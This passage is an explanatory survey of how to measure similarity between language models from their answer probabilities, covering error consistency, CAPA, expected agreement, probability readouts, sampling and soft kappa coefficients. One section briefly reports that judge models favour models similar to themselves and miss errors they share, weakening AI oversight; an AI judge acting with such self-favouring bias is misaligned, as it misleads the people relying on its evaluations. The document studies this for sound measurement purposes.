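# Measuring how similar two language models are from their full answer probabilities

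## What it means to compare two models by their answers

A simple way to compare two language models is to give them the same multiple-choice test. Each model either picks one option per question or, more informatively, assigns a probability to every option. A similarity measure turns the two sets of answers into a single number, which contains information that the two test scores lack. Two models that each get half of the questions right may have no correct answers in common, or they may give the same answer to every question, right or wrong. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and these can give very different results for the same pair of models. Much of the difference comes from whether a measure uses only the picked option or all the probabilities, and from how much agreement it attributes to chance.

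### Outputs and internals

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys two families of measures. Measures of representational similarity compare activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers produce. Measures of functional similarity compare two models' outputs on the same inputs, regardless of how each model computed them.

Comparing two models' outputs is easier than comparing their activations. The activations of two networks share no coordinate system. Reordering the neurons in a layer, for example, reorders its activations without changing what the network does. The designer of a representational measure, which compares activations, must therefore decide which changes it should ignore, such as reordering, rotation or rescaling. Functional measures, which compare outputs, need no such decision because option B is the same option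 for both models. They also work on models that a company offers only through an online interface. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer functional measures.

Comparing two models' outputs and comparing their internals can lead to different conclusions. If two models give different outputs, their internals must differ somewhere, but similar outputs can come from quite different internals. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same sorted list. Klabunde and colleagues also caution that two models may look alike only because the test questions were easy, and may give different outputs on unusual inputs.

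### Why shared mistakes matter

Much of the interest in functional similarity comes from using one language model to check or teach another. A "judge" is a model that marks or ranks the outputs of other models, and developers also train models on answers that other models have labelled. Both uses lose value when the two models make the same mistakes, since a judge will miss an error that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues designed their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), to study these uses. They found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that a model gains more from training on another model's labels when the two make different errors.

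Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, on the questions both got wrong. On average, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give one third. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures.

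The cost shows most clearly in panels of judges, where a developer asks several models to vote and hopes that their errors cancel out. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent votes (10 / 2.85). They warn that this figure describes lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families who decided whether one sentence follows from another, making the nine worth 2.18 independent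 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

Better models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested a panel of three recent models from different companies as judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each was right on 91–93% of the items, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Similarity is hard to measure from agreement alone, because models this accurate would agree very often even if they had nothing else in common.

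### Raw agreement rises with accuracy

A model's answer distribution on a question is the probabilities, summing to 1, that it gives to the possible answers. On a question with options A to D, it might be (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). The top-1 answer is the option with the highest probability, here A. Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models have the same top-1 answer.

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the questions and their errors are independent, meaning that knowing where one fails doesn't help predict where the other fails. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, and they agree on all of these because each question has only one right answer. Both are wrong on 1%. If each question has three wrong options, or distractors, and each model is equally likely to pick any of them when it is wrong, the models give the same wrong answer on a third of that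 1%. Their raw agreement is therefore about 81.3%.

The same calculation for two independent models with 50% accuracy gives 33.3% agreement, with 25% from shared right answers and 8.3% from shared wrong ones. So two weak models with a raw agreement of 60% agree far more often than independent models would, while two strong models at 81% may have nothing in common beyond high accuracy. In that case, raw agreement ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. The inflation gets worse as the test gets easier. At 97% accuracy, independent models are both right on 94% of the questions.

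### Correcting for chance

The usual remedy is a formula that statisticians have long applied to human raters, most famously in Cohen's kappa, a coefficient from 1960 for the agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories:

corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible, since agreement cannot go above 1. Independent models score 0, models that always agree score 1, and models that agree less than chance score below 0. For the two pairs above, the strong pair scores 0 and the weak pair scores (0.60 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.40, which correctly ranks the weak pair as more similar.

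The formula doesn't define agreement or "chance", and different definitions produce different measures. For example, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure observed agreement as how often two models give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one of them is wrong. They estimate chance agreement from the tendency of the other 36 models in their sample to give the same wrong answers.

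Error consistency is the version from which CAPA descends. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it to compare image-recognition networks with people. It reduces every answer to right or wrong and asks whether two models fail on the same questions. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is the value of that share for two independent models with the same accuracies, acc1 and acc2:

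chance agreement = acc1·acc2 + (1 − acc1)(1 − acc2)

The first product is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong.

Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 70 right. They are both right on 62 questions and both wrong on 12, so observed agreement is 0.62 + 0.12 = 0.74. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Error consistency is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32.

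*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete reading of a score such as 0.32. Suppose the second model copies the first model's result on some fraction of the questions and answers the rest independently. If the two models have equal accuracy, their error consistency equals the copied fraction. If their accuracies differ, this reading is less exact, because the difference caps the score. Models A and B must differ on at least 10 questions, since one has 10 more right answers, so their observed agreement cannot exceed 0.90 and their error consistency cannot exceed 0.74. For accuracies of 90% and 50%, the cap is only 0.20. A low score between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect little more than their difference in accuracy.

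If both models are perfect, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If exactly one is perfect, the score is 0 whatever the other model answers. The score is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 questions, so a difference of 0.05 between two pairs of models on a short test is weak evidence that one pair is more similar than the other.

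Researchers disagree about whether kappa is the right measure here. Kohli measures dependence with the ordinary correlation between two models' records of errors, arguing that kappa mixes dependence with how frequent errors are. Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of agreement. The choice matters less when the models are about equally accurate, because the two measures are equal when accuracy is identical. For models A and B above, the correlation is 0.33 and the error consistency is 0.32.

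### Two things that error consistency leaves out

Goel and colleagues raise two objections that apply to both numbers. The first concerns wrong answers. Once every answer becomes "right" or "wrong", two models that choose different distractors on the same question count as agreeing. Take two models that are right on the same 10% of a test and wrong on the other 90%, never with the same wrong answer. Observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and error consistency is a perfect 1, although the models pick different options on nine questions out of ten. (The example that Goel and colleagues themselves use, two models that are always wrong, is cleaner in spirit but leaves the formula at zero divided by zero.)

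The Helm figures from Kim and colleagues imply that an average pair of models gives different wrong answers on about 40% of the questions that both get wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the share is 58%. Error consistency counts these cases as agreement, just as if the wrong answers were the same. The difference matters for a panel of judges, because a vote can expose an error when the judges choose different wrong answers but not when they all choose the same one.

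The other objection is that error consistency ignores confidence. Suppose one model gives (0.49, 0.51) on a question with two options and another gives (0.51, 0.49). Their probabilities are almost identical, but their top-1 answers differ, so one counts as right and the other as wrong. If the models instead give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), they count as agreeing because their top-1 answers match, although one is nearly certain and the other is almost evenly split. A small change in the prompt could flip the second model's answer but would probably not change the first model's.

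### Expected agreement

A natural way to bring probabilities in is to ask how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution. This is the expected agreement. For one question, multiply the two probabilities for each option and add up the products; for a test, average over the questions:

expected agreement = average over questions of Σ p1(option) · p2(option)

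In a two-question example from Goel and colleagues, model 1 gives (0.8, 0.2) on one question and model 2 gives (0.6, 0.4). If each model draws its answer independently from these probabilities, both choose the first option with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the expected agreement is 0.56. On the other question the models give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), so the expected agreement is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and the average over the two questions is 0.61. The models share the same top-1 answer on each question, so raw agreement is 1. One shared answer is right and the other is wrong, so error consistency is also 1. Of the three measures, only expected agreement reflects the second model's lower confidence.

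Expected agreement needs no answer key. It doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, because it only multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option. If each model puts probability 1 on its top-1 answer, expected agreement equals raw agreement. When the probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can replace them. Tieman and Markou had each model answer every question five times and compared all 25 pairings of answers.

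Expected agreement is still a form of raw agreement, so it is also inflated when both models are accurate. Two models that each put 0.9 on the correct one of two options have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 on every question. Expected agreement also gives a slightly higher score to the pair that looks much less alike in the examples that motivated it. The near-identical distributions (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) score 0.4998, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) score 0.5098. This happens because expected agreement is the chance that two draws match, and two models with nearly even probabilities will often draw different answers even when their distributions are the same.

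### Calibration and sharpness

Because the score now depends on how confident the models are, it helps to separate two properties that everyday talk of "confidence" runs together.

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can say in advance which of its answers are wrong. With the same confidence, it would be overconfident if it were right 50% of the time and underconfident if it were right 90% of the time.

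Sharpness is how concentrated a distribution is. A model that gives four possible answers the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) is sharp even if its top answer is wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguished sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts, from calibration, which also depends on the outcomes. They drew this distinction for forecasts of quantities such as wind speed. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses the same distinction.

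A forecaster can have one of the two properties and completely lack the other. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but of little use. Gneiting and colleagues call this the climatological forecaster, and in their simulation a standard check of calibration could not distinguish it from an ideal forecaster with full knowledge of current conditions. Similarly, a model that gives 0.25 to every option of every question on a four-option test is perfectly calibrated if the correct option is equally likely to be in any position.

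Expected agreement between two models depends directly on the sharpness of their probabilities. Suppose that two models always have the same top-1 answer on two-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.82 if both give that answer a probability of 0.9, but only 0.52 if both give it 0.6. The calculation doesn't account for whether either probability is well calibrated, and users can't assume that developers have checked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on recent models from nine families. They also note that the training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to harm calibration even when it improves accuracy.

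### Three requirements for a measure

Goel and colleagues draw three requirements from criticisms of older measures. A measure should adjust for accuracy, so that two models do not look similar merely because both are accurate. It should count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It should also use the probabilities that the models give to the answer options. The measures that Goel and colleagues assess include divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical and grow as the distributions differ more.

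| Measure | Adjusts for accuracy | Distinguishes different mistakes | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | no | yes | no |
| Cohen's kappa on top-1 answers | no | yes | no |
| Error consistency | yes | no | no |
| Correlation of errors | yes | no | no |
| Divergences | no | yes | yes |
| CAPA | yes | yes | yes |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but fails the first requirement, because it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, regardless of which answers are correct. Expected agreement, which is not in the table, would meet the second and third requirements but fail the first. CAPA adds the missing correction, based on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option.

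A "yes" in the first column is weaker than it looks. Error consistency gets one, but Klein and colleagues show that a gap in accuracy between two models still limits how high it can go. The list also comes from the people who built the only measure that meets all its requirements, and other users might have asked for other things. The list does not require that a model score 1 against an exact copy of itself, or that the score stay the same when a model becomes more or less confident without changing any top-1 answer.

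## Where a model's answer probabilities come from

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Researchers have to build the distribution over answer options themselves. They can score the text of each option, read the probabilities of the answer letters, or sample many answers and count them. These methods can give different distributions for the same model and question, so a similarity score depends partly on the method.

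### Scoring each option

To score an option, a researcher places its text after the question and multiplies the probabilities the model gives each of its tokens in turn. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses the answer "umbrella", which might consist of the tokens "um" and "brella". If the model gives "um" a probability of 0.02 and "brella" a probability of 0.9 after "um", the word's probability is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Such products quickly become tiny, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the option's log-likelihood.

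The options' probabilities do not yet sum to 1, because the model could also write something else. A softmax rescales them:

p(option) = exp(log-likelihood of the option) / sum of exp(log-likelihood) over the listed options

Goel and colleagues calculated models' answer probabilities from the log-likelihoods that Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard publishes for two benchmarks. They noted that the probabilities were overconfident for instruction-tuned models.

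The rescaling discards all probability outside the listed options. Suppose that two models give these raw probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, raw | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Model 2, raw | 0.00048 | 0.00016 | 0.00012 | 0.00004 | 0.9992 |
| Either model after softmax | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |

After the softmax, the two models have identical answer probabilities, and their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.425. But if both models wrote freely, they would give the same listed option less than 0.03% of the time, because model 2 would almost always write something else.

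Totals as low as model 2's occur in practice. Jo scored survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* with a small Llama model, and the probabilities of all the listed answers to a question almost always summed to nearly 0. Training the model on such answers raised the sum, but it stayed far from 1.

Scoring whole options also penalises long ones. A five-token option whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 gets 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, less than a one-token option with a probability of 0.5.

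### Reading the answer letter

The length problem disappears if the prompt labels the options A to D and the researcher reads only the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. One run of the model then covers all the options. The researcher still rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1, which discards any probability on other tokens.

A letter's probability can also differ from the chance that the model ends up giving that answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. The model may begin with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the "A" is only an article.

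Evidence is mixed on how often a model's highest-scoring letter matches its written answer. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for three Qwen3 models on 240 reading-comprehension questions. They matched every time the researchers could extract an answer from the text. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues (2024), who found mismatches even when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The Qwen3 result is reassuring about top answers on clean prompts, but it doesn't test whether a letter with probability 0.3 appears in 30% of written answers.

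The main experiment by Guo and colleagues produced a much worse failure. They asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question, including the question's instruction to answer with a letter, and the models often answered the quoted question first. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Rescaling the probabilities of those five numbers still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts ranked correct readers above incorrect ones 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

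Supplying "Out of 100 such readers, about" as the start of the model's reply largely fixed the readout. The median combined probability of the five numbers rose above one half on all nine models tested, and the Qwen3 ranking figure rose to 62%. The forecasts were still weak, with a slightly larger squared error than always forecasting 50%.

A low total probability on the permitted answers is a warning, but the rescaled score can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence score that a software library computes from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". On trivia questions, the two words together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each Qwen3 model. The relative sizes of the two probabilities still ranked the models' right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. It is therefore worth reporting the total before rescaling and comparing the scores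 with some freely written answers.

Formatting can cause the same problem. For the model Phi-3, all five numbers in the forecasting task began with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish between them. The prompt formats for Mistral and Falcon omitted a final space, and the most probable next token was often a space or a line break instead of an answer.

### What closed models expose in 2026

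Anyone who can download a model can use either method. For closed models, the choice depends on what the provider returns. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes closed interfaces that return probabilities for the tokens a model generates but do not let users score their own text. Users of these interfaces can get letter probabilities but cannot use option scoring. Other interfaces in the same test rejected the request or returned no usable probabilities.

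Access to token probabilities varies by company, model and interface. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT models still return them, Anthropic's Claude models never have, and Google's Gemini models did at version 2.5 Pro but no longer do at 3.1 Pro. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) got probabilities for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service but not through the native Gemini interface. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned probabilities.

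Even these endpoints return only the most probable tokens: five on Azure and Fireworks AI, eight on xAI and 20 elsewhere. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also gives 20 as the documented maximum for OpenAI and Google. If an answer letter is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but cannot exceed the lowest value shown. If that value is 0.002, a researcher could fill in 0.002 or 0.000002 for the missing letter. The choice hardly affects expected agreement, but it can greatly change measures that take logarithms.

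Some researchers instead ask a closed model to write down its probabilities. In *System1-Arena* (2026), closed models return a number for each option, and any option they leave out counts as 0. Hsiao found that stated confidence, with a carefully designed prompt, has become a better signal than token probabilities when recent GPT models judge texts. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier work on health questions that found token probabilities more accurate. Neither result shows which is better for measuring similarity. A model that states 70% for option B may not choose B in 70% of its answers, so expected agreement computed from stated numbers may not equal the chance that two drawn answers match.

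### Reasoning models

Reasoning models complicate the letter method because they write a chain of thought before answering. The chain is itself a random draw, and another run may reach another conclusion. The answer distribution therefore averages over all the chains the model might write:

P(answer) = sum over chains of P(chain) · P(answer | chain)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains on a two-option question lead to B and 40% to C, and after each chain the model gives the letter it settled on a probability of 0.99. Its actual answer distribution is about (0.60, 0.40), but the letter probabilities after a single chain make it look nearly certain. Letter probabilities read before any reasoning, or with reasoning switched off as in the Qwen3 tests above, measure how the model answers without thinking, which may be quite different.

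This problem affects expected agreement less than it affects other measures. If two models both behave like the one in the example, and we read the letter probabilities after one independent chain from each, their expected agreement on the question is either about 0.98 or about 0.02. The average over many repetitions is 0.52, the correct value, so the errors largely cancel over a long test. They do not cancel for a measure that compares the shapes of the two distributions question by question, because each chain puts nearly all the probability on one letter. Such a measure needs either letter probabilities averaged over many chains or many sampled answers.

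### Estimating agreement from sampled answers

Sampling works for any model that returns text. The researcher asks the same question several times and uses each answer's share as its estimated probability. Open-ended questions need an extra step, because "umbrella" and "parasol" may count as the same answer. Jo drew 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings, and rescaled the groups' probabilities to sum to 1.

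Sampling settings change what the counts estimate. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution that answers are sampled from. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that the probabilities OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-4 did not depend on the temperature, so counts and reported probabilities can differ for the same model. Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until they cover at least 90% of the probability. A model with probabilities of (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) for answers A to D would then never answer D, and its other answers would have probabilities of about (0.74, 0.16, 0.11).

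Tieman and Markou sampled five answers per question from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, so there are 25 ways to pair an answer from one model with an answer from another. Suppose model 1 answers A, A, A, B, C and model 2 answers A, A, B, B, D. The A's match in 3 × 2 = 6 pairings and the B's in 1 × 2 = 2, so the estimated expected agreement is 8/25 = 0.32.

This estimate is unbiased. Each pairing joins one independent draw from each model, so it matches with probability Σ p1 · p2, which is the expected agreement for that question. The average of 25 pairings has the same expected value, even though the pairings reuse the same ten answers. The reuse makes the estimate noisier than one from 25 separate pairs of answers. If both models give (0.9, 0.1) on a two-option question, the true value is 0.82 and the standard error is about 0.16, compared with 0.08 for 25 separate pairs. The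 25 cross-pairings are about as precise as six separate pairs. Averaging over 500 such questions with independent draws reduces the standard error to 0.007.

Comparing a model with itself requires one change. Pairing all five answers with the same five answers would match each draw with itself, and those five matches say nothing about the model. For the answers A, A, A, B, C, all 25 pairings give (9 + 1 + 1)/25 = 0.44. Leaving out the five self-pairings gives 6/20 = 0.30. In general, if answer a appears n_a times among n draws, the unbiased estimate is:

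sum over answers of n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Including self-pairings can cause a large error. A model with the distribution (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) has an expected agreement of 0.525 with an exact copy of itself, but five draws with self-pairings included would give 0.62 on average. The researcher can also collect a second, separate set of five answers and use all 25 pairings between the two sets.

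### Shared seeds and shared prompts

All of this assumes the draws are independent. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested what happens when they are not. Ali had single models answer sets of 100 to 500 benchmark questions 30 to 100 times and checked whether the answers to certain groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together in the same runs. A model's knowledge does not change between runs, so it cannot create such groups.

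The test uses the correlations between questions. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix grows when many questions rise and fall together, and a standard result from random matrix theory gives the approximate limit of what noise alone produces. In all 12 tests with independent draws, the largest eigenvalue stayed below that limit. It exceeded the limit when all the questions in a run shared a random seed, the number that fixes the sampler's random choices, or a few-shot prompt, a set of worked examples placed before each question. The results on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU include these:

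| Model and sampling | Largest eigenvalue | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent draws | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 10.00 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared few-shot prompt | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, independent draws | 4.97 | 5.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared few-shot prompt | 11.31 | 6.89 |

The test is good at finding weak links among many questions, but it usually misses a group of about nine linked questions, so small groups could still exist even when the draws look independent.

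A shared seed has this effect because the sampler draws a random number for every token, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. With one seed for the whole run, every question gets the same numbers, so if B's number is small, B has an advantage on every question. Each answer on its own still follows the model's distribution, so the seed does not bias the estimate for a single question, but the errors no longer cancel over a long test. The problem doesn't show up in the number of right answers per run, because extra B's raise that number on questions where B is correct and lower it on the others.

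Sharing seeds between two models is worse. If the models have the same vocabulary and distribution, a shared seed gives them the same random numbers, so they choose the same token every time. Two models that both give (0.5, 0.5) would then appear to agree on every question instead of half of them. Each answer from each model therefore needs its own seed.

With shared prompts, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the correct answers in the examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy them, but its runs still agreed more on uncertain questions when they shared an example.

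### Preferences for answer letters

Some models favor one answer letter regardless of the question. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models, four times each, reordering the options so that every correct answer appeared once under each letter. In the original order, Llama-3.2-1B answered A in 81% of its replies. It did well when A was correct and worse than random guessing otherwise. After overall skill, the strongest pattern in the 24 models' errors depended on the letter of the correct answer and hardly on the question. Much of this pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B, and removing it cut the corresponding eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0.

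A preference for certain answer letters can make two models look alike or different, even if they share no knowledge. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D 58% of the time, and SmolLM2-1.7B did so 56% of the time. If both ignored the questions and drew letters at random in their observed proportions, they would agree on about 37% of questions, compared with 25% for models without a preference. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B would agree on only 23%.

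Ali recommends rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every position. With four options, a model that guesses with a fixed letter preference passes this test at most once in 256 questions. The natural equivalent for answer distributions is to average each option's probability over the four positions. The problem is probably smaller for strong models, since only three of the 24 models gave one letter in more than half of their replies, and all three were small. Ali did not test how much letter preference affects studies of shared wrong answers.

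### Uncertainty when each model appears in many pairs

Studies of similarity often report an average or a correlation across all pairs of models, but these pairs are far from independent observations. The 38 models in the study by Tieman and Markou form 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model shifts 37 scores.

Tieman and Markou make this precise by splitting a pair's score into an overall mean, one effect for each model, and a remainder specific to the pair. If the model effects have variance σ_g² and the remainders have variance σ_e², the average over all pairs of M models has variance:

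4σ_g² / M + σ_e² / (number of pairs)

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows. With 38 models and both variances equal to 1, the total is 4/38 + 1/703 = 0.107. Treating the 703 pairs as independent would give 3/703 = 0.004, making the standard error five times too small. Equal variances are a realistic assumption because they make model effects two thirds of the variation between pairs, and Tieman and Markou attribute 61–85% of the variation in their ranked scores for shared wrong answers to such effects.

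They therefore resample models instead of pairs, a method called a model-level bootstrap. They draw 38 models at random from the original 38, allowing repeats, and form all the pairs among them, leaving out any pair of a model with itself. They then recalculate the result. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty interval. In 300 simulations with no true association, the interval wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

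The interval reflects uncertainty about which models were included in the study, but it treats the questions and sampled answers as fixed. For a single pair's score, the two models are already fixed, so the researcher should resample the questions rather than the models.

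## Soft versions of Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

Unlike expected agreement, Cohen's kappa and related coefficients correct for chance. They need no answer key because they estimate chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. Researchers have adapted them to probabilities in several ways, and these versions work well for some tasks but badly for multiple-choice questions.

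### Chance agreement from category frequencies

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain the standard coefficients with an example in which two coders label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. Coder A labels 30 as statements and coder B labels 40. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so observed agreement is 0.70.

Cohen's kappa asks how often the two would agree if each kept their own category frequencies but assigned the labels independently. With f1(k) and f2(k) as the shares of items that the two raters put in category k:

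chance agreement (Cohen) = Σ f1(k) · f2(k)

Here that is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348.

Scott's pi, which dates from 1955, assumes instead that chance labels from both raters follow one common distribution. The best estimate of it is the average of their frequencies:

chance agreement (Scott) = Σ [(f1(k) + f2(k)) / 2]²

The coders' average frequencies are 0.35 and 0.65, so chance agreement is 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545 and pi is 0.341. Pi never exceeds kappa on the same data, because Scott's chance agreement is larger than Cohen's by Σ [(f1(k) − f2(k)) / 2]². The difference is 0.005 in this example and zero if the two coders have the same category frequencies.

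Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Its observed agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three coders label an utterance as a statement and the third labels it as a request, observed agreement is 1/3. Chance agreement is computed from the labels of all raters pooled together. If 30% of these are "statement" and 70% are "request", chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Despite its name, the coefficient generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much confusion in later work.

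Researchers still use hard-label kappa to check human and model judges. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination in models that process audio, uses it to compare two evaluators who label each response "grounded" or "hallucinated". *Pothen* (2026), which tests whether models can tell where a cultural object comes from, uses it to compare a judge model with human labels. The two agreed 89.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.787, which implies chance agreement was about one half.

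### From labels to probabilities

Goel and colleagues give soft versions of all three coefficients. Expected agreement takes the place of observed agreement, and the average probability that a model gives to a category takes the place of the category's frequency. (Texts on kappa often use "expected agreement" for the chance term, which is a different quantity.) If p̄1(k) is model 1's average probability for category k over all items, the chance terms are:

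soft Cohen: Σ p̄1(k) · p̄2(k)

soft Scott: Σ [(p̄1(k) + p̄2(k)) / 2]²

soft Fleiss, for M models: Σ [(p̄1(k) + … + p̄M(k)) / M]²

The usual chance correction then gives the score. For soft Fleiss' kappa, Goel and colleagues still compute observed agreement by counting labels. A fully soft version averages the expected agreement over all pairs of models, and with two models it equals soft Scott's pi. When every model puts probability 1 on one category per item, all three coefficients equal their hard-label values.

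An example from Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, shows how much the probabilities can matter. Two models give these probabilities to three categories:

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) |
| 3 | (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) | (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) |

The top-1 answers match on every item, so hard kappa and hard pi are both 1. But the models disagree completely about the second most likely category, and their expected agreement is 0.295. Their average probabilities are (0.350, 0.317, 0.333) and (0.483, 0.183, 0.333), so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.338. Soft Cohen is (0.295 − 0.338) / 0.662 = −0.07, and soft Scott is −0.08.

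In soft Cohen's kappa, expected agreement minus the chance term equals the covariance across items between the two models' probabilities for a category, summed over categories. The score is positive if the models tend to raise their probability for a category on the same items. A model that gives every item the same distribution has zero covariance with any other model, so its score is 0, even against a copy of itself. The score against a copy is undefined if the model always puts probability 1 on the same category.

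### Fuzzy kappas: product or minimum

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) traces softened kappas to geographers who compared maps pixel by pixel. Shifting a map with a checkerboard pattern by one pixel gives a kappa of −1 between the old and new maps, although they are the same for practical purposes. The geographers therefore let a pixel belong partly to the categories of its neighbours. *Fuzzy kappa for the agreement measure of fuzzy classifications* (Dou, Ren and colleagues, 2007) extends the method to raters who give each item a degree of membership in every category, and applies it to MRI images.

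A fuzzy kappa needs a rule for combining two degrees of membership in the same category. Dou and colleagues used the smaller of the two. Observed agreement is then:

average over items of Σ min(m1(k), m2(k))

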